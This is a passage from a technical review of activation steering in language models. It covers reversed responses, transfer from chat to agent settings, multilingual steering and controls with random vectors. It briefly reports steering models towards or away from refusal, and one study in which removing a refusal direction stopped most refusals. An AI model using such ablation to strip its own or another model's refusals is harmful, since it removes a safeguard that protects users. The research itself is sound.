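A fixed prompt gives the same logits each time, so these reversals don't come from random sampling of answers. There is still a sense in which they could be due to chance. Inputs differ in countless ways, and adding any vector will push some answers slightly up and others slightly down. If the effects are normally distributed, the share below zero depends only on the average effect divided by the standard deviation:

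| Inputs that move the wrong way | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.88 |
| 10% | 1.28 |
| 33% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0 |

A vector with no average effect would move about 50% of inputs the wrong way, and the results from Braun and colleagues fit this. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and the average effect was below zero for some types of prompt. On the six most steerable, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way. If those effects were normally distributed, the average would be about 0.8 to 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so even the best vectors' effects vary widely between inputs.

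The share of inputs that move the wrong way counts a change of −0.01 the same as a change of −3. Reporting how many inputs fall by at least half a logit, for example, would show whether the reversals are large enough to matter. Researchers could also test random vectors of the same length. If these vectors produced the same spread of effects around zero, there would be little reason to look for a separate cause of the reversals.

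The chance selection of training examples could also cause reversals. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests the effect of this selection on Gemma 2 2B by training each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept. Spherical Steering gained an average of 0.0009 on an overall score, with a typical standard deviation of 0.043 between the sets, so the choice of examples could easily decide whether it helped or hurt. This is less of a concern for Braun's vectors, which use 250 pairs. On most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Some of that similarity arises because the smaller sets are part of the larger one, but a bad selection is still unlikely to explain reversals on a third of the inputs.

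Scatter around zero can't explain two separate peaks, or a slope that depends on the answer letter. If either appears, something about the vector or the behaviour must differ systematically between groups of inputs.

### The wrong feature

Steerability bias is the best evidence that vectors pick up something besides the intended behaviour. It fits an earlier finding, cited by *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), that features of the answer format can dominate a model's final choice even when the model represents the information the task requires.

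For each of seven datasets, *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* lists the steering vector with the highest direction accuracy, apparently the share of prompts that moved the intended way. The best vectors scored between 65.7% and 77.1%, but six of the seven came from a different dataset than the one they were tested on. For a dataset about general self-awareness, the best vector came from a dataset about accepting a more helpful goal. It moved 72.6% of the prompts the intended way, even though its cosine with the self-awareness vector was −0.42, meaning it pointed partly away from the direction that was supposed to represent the behaviour. Choosing the best of many vectors will produce some good matches by chance, but this result would still be odd if each vector worked mainly by adding its own concept.

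A direction can also detect a concept but suppress it when added to the model's activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds such directions in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Texts that contain the concept produce activations further along these directions, but adding more of the direction reliably reduces the concept in the output, and the decrease is approximately monotonic.

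Such a vector alone would not explain why most inputs in a dataset respond normally and some reverse. But the residual stream adds up the outputs of many heads, so a difference of means could combine ordinary and inverted directions. If the relative influence of these directions varied between inputs, the same vector could promote the behaviour on some inputs and suppress it on others, though this has not been established.

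### Several behaviours under one label

Tan and colleagues suggest that a dataset on which steering works badly may contain several behaviours that the model represents separately. One of the datasets, for example, is meant to measure willingness to manipulate people by asking the model whether it would make certain statements. One statement is a promise to communicate true motives clearly, so the answer that matches the behaviour is "No". For a statement in favour of deceiving people, it would be "Yes". Both answers have the same label, but a model might represent rejecting a promise of honesty quite differently from endorsing deception.

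When the pairs differ in more than one way, their average difference can point away from the minority's difference. Suppose 70% of the pairs have the difference (2, 0) and 30% have (−1, 1). The steering vector is 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (1.1, 0.3), and its dot product with the second difference is −1.1 + 0.3 = −0.8. Adding the vector therefore moves activations away from the second behaviour, and the minority inputs may become anti-steerable.

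A reversal requires the two differences to point in opposing directions. If they were at right angles, their average would still have a positive dot product with both, so steering would be weaker but would not reverse. Braun describes many of the differences in the least steerable datasets as scattered or even orthogonal to the steering vector, which explains a weak effect better than a reversed one. The share of training pairs with a negative cosine might predict anti-steerable inputs more directly than the average cosine does.

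*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to look for several behaviours combined in one vector. The method matches each activation from a text with the concept to its nearest neighbour among activations from texts without it, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This produces candidate component directions, and the researchers steer with each one to interpret it. If the original vector does combine several behaviours, the components should have fewer anti-steerable inputs than it does, at least on the questions they apply to.

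### A curved representation

Braun favours a more general explanation, that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. The direction that increases the behaviour may change from one activation to another, so adding the same vector everywhere would suit some inputs better than others.

Steering can reverse only if the local direction turns more than 90 degrees away from the vector. A smaller turn would only weaken the effect. Small doses can't distinguish a straight representation from a smoothly curved one because, as Tan and colleagues note, any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that the same direction works everywhere.

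Braun concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't solve it. The main argument for this is that all seven types of training prompt led to similar reliability, and the same datasets did well or badly with each. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. But all seven types used the same questions and labels, so a label that covered several behaviours would cause the same trouble in every one, and better data could fix that.

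Mostly the same datasets were hard to steer whichever prompt type produced the vector, but which inputs responded well varied much more. Input-level results for vectors from prompts with five worked examples were negatively correlated with those for several of the other prompt types. The vectors also differed in direction, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. An input can therefore be anti-steerable for one vector and respond normally to another for the same behaviour, so the reversal isn't a fixed property of the input.

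This fits a curved representation, since different vectors would suit different parts of the curve, but it fits a mixture of behaviours equally well, since each prompt type could emphasise a different behaviour. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by mapping how the activation differences vary within a dataset. The differences should form distinct clusters if there is a mixture of behaviours, or turn gradually if the representation is curved.

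### Adjusting the dose to the input

If inputs respond differently, one remedy is to steer each one differently. For refusal, varying the dose can work well. In *Genesis Steering*, one vector for Tülu-3-8B scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on three types of prompt, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers considered all the doses they had tested. For half of the prompts in one set, a coefficient of 1 was enough to flip the model between refusing and complying, but in three of the other four sets the median was 5. Using a coefficient of 3 for every prompt would have left the model's behavior unchanged on many of the prompts in those three sets.

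Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set the dose automatically for each token. They train a classifier at each layer to distinguish activations from unwanted text, such as toxic language, from activations on neutral text. The classifier's output is a number g between 0 and 1, which scales the intervention. For an ordinary steering vector, the steered activation becomes

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad 0 \le g(h) \le 1$$

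With α = 2, a token that the classifier rates 90% likely to be toxic receives 1.8v, and one rated 5% likely receives 0.1v. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that scaling the vector this way reduces toxicity more than uniform steering does for the same loss of general performance, and that it works better than three other methods that adapt to the input.

Scaling the dose by g mainly prevents unnecessary steering. Because g can't be negative, it can reduce a push in the wrong direction but never reverse it. The classifier learns whether a text needs steering, not how the model will respond, so a toxic prompt that steering moves the wrong way would still receive nearly the full dose. Average toxicity can fall even if the responses to some prompts become more toxic.

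Changing the steering layer or direction could help more. *Where to Steer* (2026) observes that the best layer varies between inputs and learns to predict it from the input's representation. This could help inputs that reverse at the fixed layer Tan and colleagues used but respond normally at another. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses a direction for each input by matching its activations to clusters, which would suit a label that covers several behaviours. To show that either method solves the problem, researchers would need to compare the share of anti-steerable inputs with and without it, using the same definition and questions.

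In the opening example, switching off steering for the 40 reversed inputs would raise the average slope from 0.8 to 1.2, and flipping the vector's sign for them would raise it to 1.6. A researcher could find the right sign by trying a small dose on each input and measuring the slope. On a multiple-choice question, however, this requires knowing which answer matches the behaviour, and a rule that uses this information could select the answer without a steering vector. In a fair test, the researcher would have to predict the sign from the input alone, then check the prediction on questions not used in training.

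## Does a curve measured in one setting hold in another?

A steering vector that works in one setting usually has some effect in others, but the dose it needs and the size of the effect can change a lot. Researchers mostly measure steering curves on short, plain prompts, while developers may want to steer models that follow long instructions, hold conversations or use tools. In one comparison, moving from chat to tool use cut the dose needed for half the full effect by more than a third on two models and raised it by a fifth on another.

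### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested whether a vector extracted under one prompt works under another. For each behaviour, they wrote one instruction that encourages it and one that discourages it. For example, in a dataset about whether the model thinks it is unobserved, the encouraging instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put these instructions either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

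In two tests, the researchers took the vector from neutral prompts and applied it to prompts where the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, which were harsher, they took it from prompts with an encouraging system message and applied it to prompts with a discouraging user message, or the reverse.

They measured transfer by relative steerability:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

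Here s(v, B) is the slope of the steering curve when vector v is added in setting B. The vector v_A comes from the original setting A, and v_B comes from B. Tan and colleagues scaled the vectors to the same length so that one would not look better just because it was longer.

Relative steerability compares the old vector, v_A, with v_B, a vector made for the new setting. Testing whether v_A's curve still holds requires comparing its own slopes in the two settings. Suppose v_A has a slope of 2 in its original setting and 0.4 in the new one, where v_B has a slope of 0.5. The relative steerability is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which looks like good transfer even though v_A's curve is five times flatter in the new setting.

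A vector extracted in one setting can have a stronger effect in another than a vector extracted there. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) extracted a direction for calling tools from a setup with three tools and applied it to six other tools in new setups. For five of the six, it had a stronger effect than the tool's own vector at equal length.

Tan and colleagues also compared slopes before and after the change of prompt. Across datasets, the rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. These correlations reflect only the order of the datasets, not the size of the slopes, and some of the agreement comes from behaviours that barely respond to steering under any prompt. Steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly on Qwen, and on some datasets it worked far better or worse than the original slopes would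 suggest.

Vectors transferred best between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This similarity is a weak guide, however, as the correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered propensity was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The difference in propensity correlated more strongly with the cosine between vectors from the two settings, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour therefore tends to change which vector researchers extract, but has less effect on how well the old vector works. Tan and colleagues still consider the weaker transfer between settings with different behaviour a problem, because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

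A changed slope is also hard to interpret. An encouraging instruction raises propensity before any steering. If the curve flattens near the top, the slope may fall because the model starts closer to the top, even if the vector works as it did before.

### Potency and efficacy

A new setting can change a direction's potency (how much dose the effect needs) or its efficacy (how large the effect can get). The ratio of the effects in the two settings at a single dose cannot show which changed. Measuring potency and efficacy separately avoids this ambiguity.

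In an invented example, a vector makes a model in chat refuse up to 50% of requests (the ceiling) and reaches half of that at a dose of 20 (the midpoint). Agent X has the same ceiling but a midpoint of 10. Agent Y has the same midpoint as chat but a ceiling of 80%. All three curves follow the logistic formula with h = 2 and a bottom of zero.

| Dose | Chat | Agent X | Agent Y | X ÷ chat | Y ÷ chat |
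|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 47.1% | 49.2% | 75.3% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The vector is more potent for Agent X and has greater efficacy for Agent Y, but a test at dose 20 alone would show an effect 1.6 times as large in both agents. The difference between potency and efficacy matters in practice because no dose would make Agent X refuse more than half of the requests.

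The ratio for Agent X falls towards 1 because both curves approach the same ceiling. It never drops below 1, so a difference in midpoint alone would not make an agent look more responsive at one dose and less responsive at another. A small difference in ceiling as well would be enough to do that. If Agent X had a ceiling of 45%, its ratio would be 3.1 at dose 5 and 0.94 at dose 80.

### From chat to agents

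Pinto, an independent researcher who wrote the preprint alone, measured whole curves in both a chat setting and an agent setting. In chat, the model received a single request. In the agent setting, it received the same request inside a ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. The tools were dummies that always returned the same answers. Pinto used the same vector and layer in both settings, with about 200 requests per model.

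These are the results for steering towards refusal, leaving out one failed fit:

| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent ÷ chat | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.78 to 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −1.30 to 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −945 to −806 |

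The vector was less potent in the agent setting than in chat on Llama, and more potent on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. Gemma reaches half effect in the agent setting at 62% of its chat dose, almost the same proportion as Qwen2.5-7B, although the raw shifts (886 and 12.4) are very different.

The fitted ceilings in the two settings differed by at most 0.013. Pinto does not conclude that efficacy is the same, partly because a ceiling does not measure whether the output is still coherent at doses that approach it. The share of refusals also cannot exceed 100%, so two curves that approach this limit will have similar ceilings even if they differ in other ways. In nine of the ten curves that Pinto checked for coherence, the midpoint was clearly below the dose at which coherence had half collapsed.

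An earlier version of the preprint gave each model a single ratio of agent effect to chat effect, from 0.43 to 2.00, and described some models as amplifying the effect of steering and others as weakening it. With full curves, Pinto found that whether a model amplifies or weakens the effect depends on the dose. Across doses, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 on Llama and from 0.84 to 10.05 on Qwen2.5-7B. All five cases in this analysis, which also covered steering away from refusal, had ratios both above and below 1. A summary over all doses can also disagree with the result at a single dose. Llama's ratio was 0.97 when Pinto compared areas under the curves but 1.11 at the highest dose, and neither confidence interval included 1.

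At some doses, the ratio is close to 1 even though the curve has shifted from the one measured in chat. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at dose 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53, but the midpoint had risen by a fifth on one model and fallen by over a third on the other. Both doses are far above the midpoints, where two curves with similar ceilings have a ratio near 1 even if their midpoints differ.

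Pinto also tested some simple explanations for the shifts. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cases checked, so the same added vector was larger relative to them. This should lower the midpoint by about the same percentage, but Qwen2.5-7B's midpoint fell by more than that, and Llama's rose. The activations also started at different positions along the refusal direction in the two settings. A formula that combines both differences predicts that Llama's midpoint would fall by about 40%, but it rose by 21%.

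### A false shift

The omitted case is OLMo-2-7B, where the agent's output broke down at high doses and the software fitted a falling curve. Its midpoint was 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat. The apparent loss of potency is far greater than Llama's, but it depends on whether the formula suits the data. The narrow 95% interval for the shift, from 18.9 to 21.8, doesn't test this, because it only reflects how much the result varies when the requests are resampled and the same formula is fitted again.

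The way the analysis handled incoherent output made the problem worse. At dose 43, none of the 200 chat outputs was coherent, so that dose dropped out of the chat curve, but it stayed in the agent curve because two agent outputs were coherent. Their standard error was undefined, and the software replaced it with the minimum allowed value. The fit gives more weight to points with smaller standard errors, so it weighted this point most heavily even though it had the least data.

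Pinto also calculated where the measured responses crossed one half, without fitting a curve. By this measure, the agent's crossing came 3.6 units before the chat crossing, whereas the fitted curves put it 20.4 units after. Pinto does not treat −3.6 as the corrected shift, because the data do not identify a shift. The comparison is still a useful check, because in the eight cases with fitted curves, the two methods disagreed about the direction of the shift only in the two that Pinto had already excluded on other grounds.

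### How far the agent result goes

The claim that potency can move in either direction depends on Llama alone, since no other model had a reliable increase. Pinto sets a validity limit on dose because, in theory, very large doses make the prompt irrelevant. When Pinto drops the doses above that limit, Llama's shift is still positive at 1.35, but the interval now includes zero (−0.03 to 1.59). However, Pinto calculates that the study's admission rules made increases harder to detect than decreases, so finding only one does not show that increases are rare.

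Besides the difference in scaffold, the chat prompt includes an instruction that favours compliance, and the agent prompt does not. This instruction could raise the dose needed to produce refusals in chat and so explain part of the drop on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. A similar change had no clear effect in Pinto's earlier work, but that test covered one model family at a single dose.

Pinto tried to predict the shifts from measurements made before the model generates any text. The predictor ranked the first four models perfectly, then the first five. Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered the prediction that its midpoint would rise and that, relative to activation length, it would rise more than any other model's, but the midpoint fell. The earlier rankings were weak evidence because Pinto had developed the predictor on those five models.

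The study also does not show which feature of the agent setting moves the midpoint. Pinto designed an experiment that would change the scaffold's format while keeping the task information the same, but never ran the experiment because a preliminary check found no measurement that could rank the changes reliably. Until someone runs it, developers cannot infer an agent's dose from chat results and need to measure the curve in the setting where they plan to steer.

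### Other languages

Vectors often work across languages, though unevenly. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took vectors for types of figurative language from one language and added them while the model wrote in another. Across 408 comparisons, the average share of texts with the intended type rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. In English, Spanish and German, vectors from other languages often did as well as the language's own. They always did worse in Bengali and usually did worse in Chinese and Italian. Readers can't tell from these averages whether Bengali needs a higher dose or has a lower maximum effect.

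Some of the apparent transfer may not depend on the language of the vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered a model on maths problems in 12 languages, using vectors of equal length. The average score was 65.9 with each language's own vector and 63.6 with the nearest language's. With the most distant language's vector it was 62.1, no better than the 62.4 with a random vector.

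*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that a sentiment vector built from words in many languages worked better than an English-only vector on Gemma-3 in languages with less training data. In English, the two vectors' success rates were within a percentage point of each other on all three models tested. The source language also matters. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that removing a refusal direction extracted from English or Belarusian stopped most refusals in all the languages tested, while removing directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect in English.

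Using the same dose for every language can improve average performance but harm performance in some languages. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.6 for every language to improve performance in the target language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy fell in three of the nine languages.

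### Long conversations

A dose that works for one reply may be too weak or too destructive ten replies later. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* chose settings for Qwen3-8B on the first reply and kept them for 20 turns. With difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell from 93% to 80%. Those replies stayed on the concept, so they must have become less fluent.

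Scores could fall during a conversation because the later requests are harder to steer, so *DIAL* (2026), which trains a model to respond to graded steering, also tests each request on its own. Over turns 2 to 10, scores were 0.65 points lower in the conversation than for the same requests asked alone. By turn 10 the score in the conversation was 0.75, still well above the 0.16 without steering. When the training included earlier conversation turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, so at least part of the decline was avoidable.

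The damage can grow over a conversation even if the dose inside the model stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured how far steering moved the activations of Llama-3.3-70B along the vector. With one method, this distance stayed constant over the conversation, but in a test on dismissiveness the share of repeated four-token sequences within each reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. In a test on dishonesty, the share stayed below 5%. The rise may occur because each steered reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so repetition in one reply makes repetition in later replies more likely. If so, the highest usable dose would fall as the conversation gets longer, at least for some traits.

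### New versions of a model

Developers often train a base model further to follow instructions or solve maths problems. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in one version of a model, then applied them to another. On base models, vectors from the instruction-following or maths versions produced 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors did. This measure resembles relative steerability, and the results suggest that further training preserves part of the vectors' effect.

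Further training can also change how strongly a model responds to steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that instruction-trained Llama-3.2 was 1.33 times as sensitive to emotion steering as its base version. The ratio was 1.21 for Gemma-2, and there was almost no difference for Qwen2.5. As with chat and agents, a single ratio does not show whether the effect begins at a lower dose or becomes larger.

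Finding the old vector intact in the new model also does not show that the old steering curve still applies. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering permanently into a model's weights and then trained the model further. The training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet in some cases the steered behaviour largely disappeared. The model may have learned to produce its original behaviour in a way that the old direction does not control. If so, the old curve would not apply to the new model.

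## Can a wrong direction also give a smooth rising curve?

Yes, a vector for a different concept, or even a random vector, can steadily move the measured behaviour the intended way. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents unless researchers have also tested other vectors at the same doses.

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows why. In that model, the difference between two answers' logits changes linearly with the dose:

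$$m(\alpha) = m(0) + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

where w is the difference between the two rows of the matrix that produces those logits. This is a straight line for every vector v. Suppose w is (1, 2). The unit fear vector from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), gives a slope of 2.2. The vector (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to it, yet it also gives a rising straight line, with a slope of 0.4. About half of all random vectors would give a rising line and the other half a falling one.

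Real models are not linear, but a smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, so a wrong vector can also give a steady rise at small doses. The slope can still distinguish the right vector from the wrong ones if they all have the same length.

### Function vectors against other vectors of the same length

A function vector is a steering vector for a task, such as translating a word. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared two function vectors with other vectors of equal length. One was for translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, and the other was for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B. They built each vector from prompts with ten correct examples, such as "dog" with "perro", by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that helped most with the task. They then added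 it to prompts where the same answers were shuffled, so that "dog" might go with "gato".

The score is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the rise from replacing the last token's activation at every later layer with the activation from the correct prompt. That replacement made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

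| Vector added | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Difference between the correct and shuffled versions of the prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Function vector for another task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random vector | −0.316 | 0.175 |

On Llama, only the task's own function vector works. On Qwen, three other vectors do at least as well, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank them. Two of them come from the same task, so their effect isn't surprising. The third is the function vector for another task, which is a problem because a researcher who tested it alone could have mistaken it for a past-tense direction. Each function vector is an average over prompts with correct examples, with no comparison group subtracted. On Qwen, the two tasks' function vectors may therefore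 share something general, such as a tendency to follow the pattern in the examples.

These results come from one layer and one dose per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. At that dose, the function vector on Qwen was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts, and on Llama it was 26 times as long. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the length of that typical difference, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. They conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model produces when it does the task.

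The vectors may still work at natural doses despite the small scores. If the score were proportional to the dose, dividing the dose by 77 would cut Qwen's score from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the measured score. The same calculation gives 0.032 for Llama, about twice the measured score. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect, scoring 0.014 on Qwen and −0.015 on Llama. In these settings, a natural-sized change at one token and one layer has little effect, whatever its direction.

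### Borrowed vectors for sycophancy

To test vectors made for another purpose, Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from a public library built without data about sycophancy. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the three role vectors lowered the logit difference for sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. Their average curve fell steadily as the coefficient rose to the value chosen for the test, but the curves were not monotonic over the whole range from negative to positive coefficients.

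The role vectors are nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Cosines were also a poor guide to how the role vectors' effects compared with each other. On Gemma, the judge and peacekeeper vectors have a cosine of 0.65, but at the same coefficient the judge vector lowered the logit difference by 0.56 and the peacekeeper vector by only 0.05.

A skeptic is less likely to agree with people, so it makes sense that a skeptic vector reduces sycophancy. But a researcher who saw only the curve could not tell whether the vector represented sycophancy, skepticism or something else that affects agreement.

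Kelkar and colleagues also tested ten random vectors at each coefficient. On Gemma, these lowered the logit difference by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between vectors. The three role vectors lowered it by 0.52 to 0.71, more than two standard deviations beyond that average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The judge vector lowered it by 1.70, only about one standard deviation more than the random average. If the random effects follow a normal distribution, about one random vector in six would lower it at least as much.

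The purpose-built vector has the same problem. At a coefficient of −200, it lowered Qwen's logit difference by 1.97, while the random vectors lowered it by 1.10 on average. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may come from a general sensitivity to perturbation.

The signs support this explanation. Adding the ten random vectors at +200 gave the average reduction of 0.76, and subtracting them at −200 gave the reduction of 1.10. If each vector had a linear effect, reversing its sign would turn a reduction into an increase. Strong steering plausibly causes a reduction in both cases by weakening the model's preferences. Qwen starts with a logit difference of 3.00 in favour of the sycophantic answer, so anything that moves it towards indifference looks like a reduction in sycophancy.

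Researchers can remove such an effect by taking half the difference between the responses at α and −α:

$$m_{\text{dir}}(\alpha) = \frac{m(\alpha) - m(-\alpha)}{2}$$

A change that is the same at positive and negative coefficients cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The steerability slope used by Tan and colleagues also removes this change, because their coefficients are symmetric around zero.

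### Controls that match more than length

Raj provides the broadest evidence that ordinary steering vectors do more than push a model in a random direction. Across four models and seven behaviours, they clearly outperformed three kinds of control at the chosen doses. The first was a random vector of the same length, and the second was a vector computed in the usual way from examples with shuffled labels. The third matched the steering vector on how much it changed the model's output on unrelated text, measured by KL divergence. The third control is useful because vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

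A less obvious weakness of shuffled labels is that the control can contain part of the vector it is supposed to test. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines this leakage in controls that are built the same way as the original vector but with random signs. Suppose researchers randomly flip the sign of each training pair's activation difference, average the results and rescale the average to the original length. If each difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, as in the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis, and the rest of each difference is unrelated noise, the control typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.36 with the steering vector. Adding more pairs does not reduce this. A random vector of 4,096 numbers typically has an absolute cosine of 0.01.

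Half of these controls would point partly towards the behaviour and half partly away from it. Their effects may therefore average close to zero even when a single control has a strong effect, so researchers should use several controls and report each one's cosine with the steering vector.

### The letter or the meaning?

If the answer that matches a behaviour is always labelled C, a vector that makes the model more likely to choose C gives the same rising curve as one that makes the behaviour more likely. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping the vector and dose fixed and changing which letter goes with which answer.

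Shih and colleagues did this with two arbitrary labels, 0 and 1. Each question appeared in two versions, with the correct answer assigned to label 0 in one and label 1 in the other. Let g₀ and g₁ be the changes that steering causes, in these two versions, in the log-probability of label 0 minus that of label 1. The researchers split the effect into two parts:

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

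S measures the part of the steering effect that follows the correct answer, and T measures the part that favours the same label whichever answer is correct. On Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094, which gives g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.78, so steering favoured label 1 whichever label was correct. On Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225, which gives g₀ = −0.03 and g₁ = 0.48. Steering had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and favoured label 0 when label 0 was wrong.

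Without steering, Qwen followed the label assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. S became more negative when the researchers kept only pairs that the model had solved in both versions, so an inability to follow the labels does not explain these results. The vectors therefore do not carry a general signal for "the correct answer". They may still represent their tasks, because there is no obvious reason why a vector that promotes Spanish words would also promote an arbitrary label that stands for one.

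*What Does Activation Steering Control?* ran a larger test on a concept that the labels should represent. It tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. The researchers built the vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then tested them at one fixed dose under all six assignments of those meanings to the letters.

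In the table, the letter effect is the push towards the letter that was the target when the researchers built the vector. The meaning effect is the push towards whichever letter now has the target meaning. Both are changes in log-likelihood differences, minus the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
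| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Each meaning appears equally often with each letter across the six assignments, so averaging separates the effects of letter and meaning. The average letter effect is 3.60 and the average meaning effect is 1.02. Their sum is 4.61, almost exactly the original effect of 4.63. The vectors do promote the intended meaning, but more than three-quarters of the original effect comes from the letters. A researcher who tested only the original assignment would have attributed the whole effect to meaning.

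The vectors seem to encode something like "the third label" rather than just a particular token. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had pushed the model towards C pushed it towards Z or 3, even if that option appeared in a different row.

This problem partly reflects the training prompts, which always paired each letter with the same meaning. Balancing the letters should help, although Tan and colleagues found that the answer letter still affected steering in their balanced datasets. The layer may matter too. On NormBank, the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers. The meaning effect was larger on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about whether actions are good or bad. But the researchers steered at middle layers there instead of three-quarters of the way up, so the difference may come from the layer rather than the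 subject.

The effects of some interventions do change with context as they should. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the activation at one written state to represent the opposite value of a hidden bit, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which could not happen if the vector merely favoured one answer.

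A function vector for the first version of the task produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within the 16 dimensions that the researchers used to edit the state. Judged by output alone, it looks like a weaker form of the same edit.

### Side effects on other numbers

Heinzerling and Inui provide the most direct evidence that a direction can produce an ordered response in a property other than its target, because they measured side effects across a range of doses. They added the direction for one property, such as birth year, while asking the model about another, such as year of death. In Llama 2 13B, the mean rank correlation between the dose and the answer was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so the directions affected other properties almost as consistently as the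 targeted one.

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general scale from small to large for many properties, while the larger one combines such a scale with more specific directions. They also reply that some properties really do vary together. Someone born a century later should also die later, and the birth-year direction affected years of death with a correlation of 0.68. Places at higher elevations tend to have smaller populations, and latitude is related to population because more people live in the northern hemisphere.

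This reply can't account for all the side effects. The tests covered every combination of properties, including birth year with elevation, even though towns don't have birth years and people don't have elevations. If the 0.18 reported with the mean correlation of 0.58 is a standard deviation, zero lies 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. So at most about 9% of the combinations could have had a correlation of zero or less, whatever the shape of the distribution.

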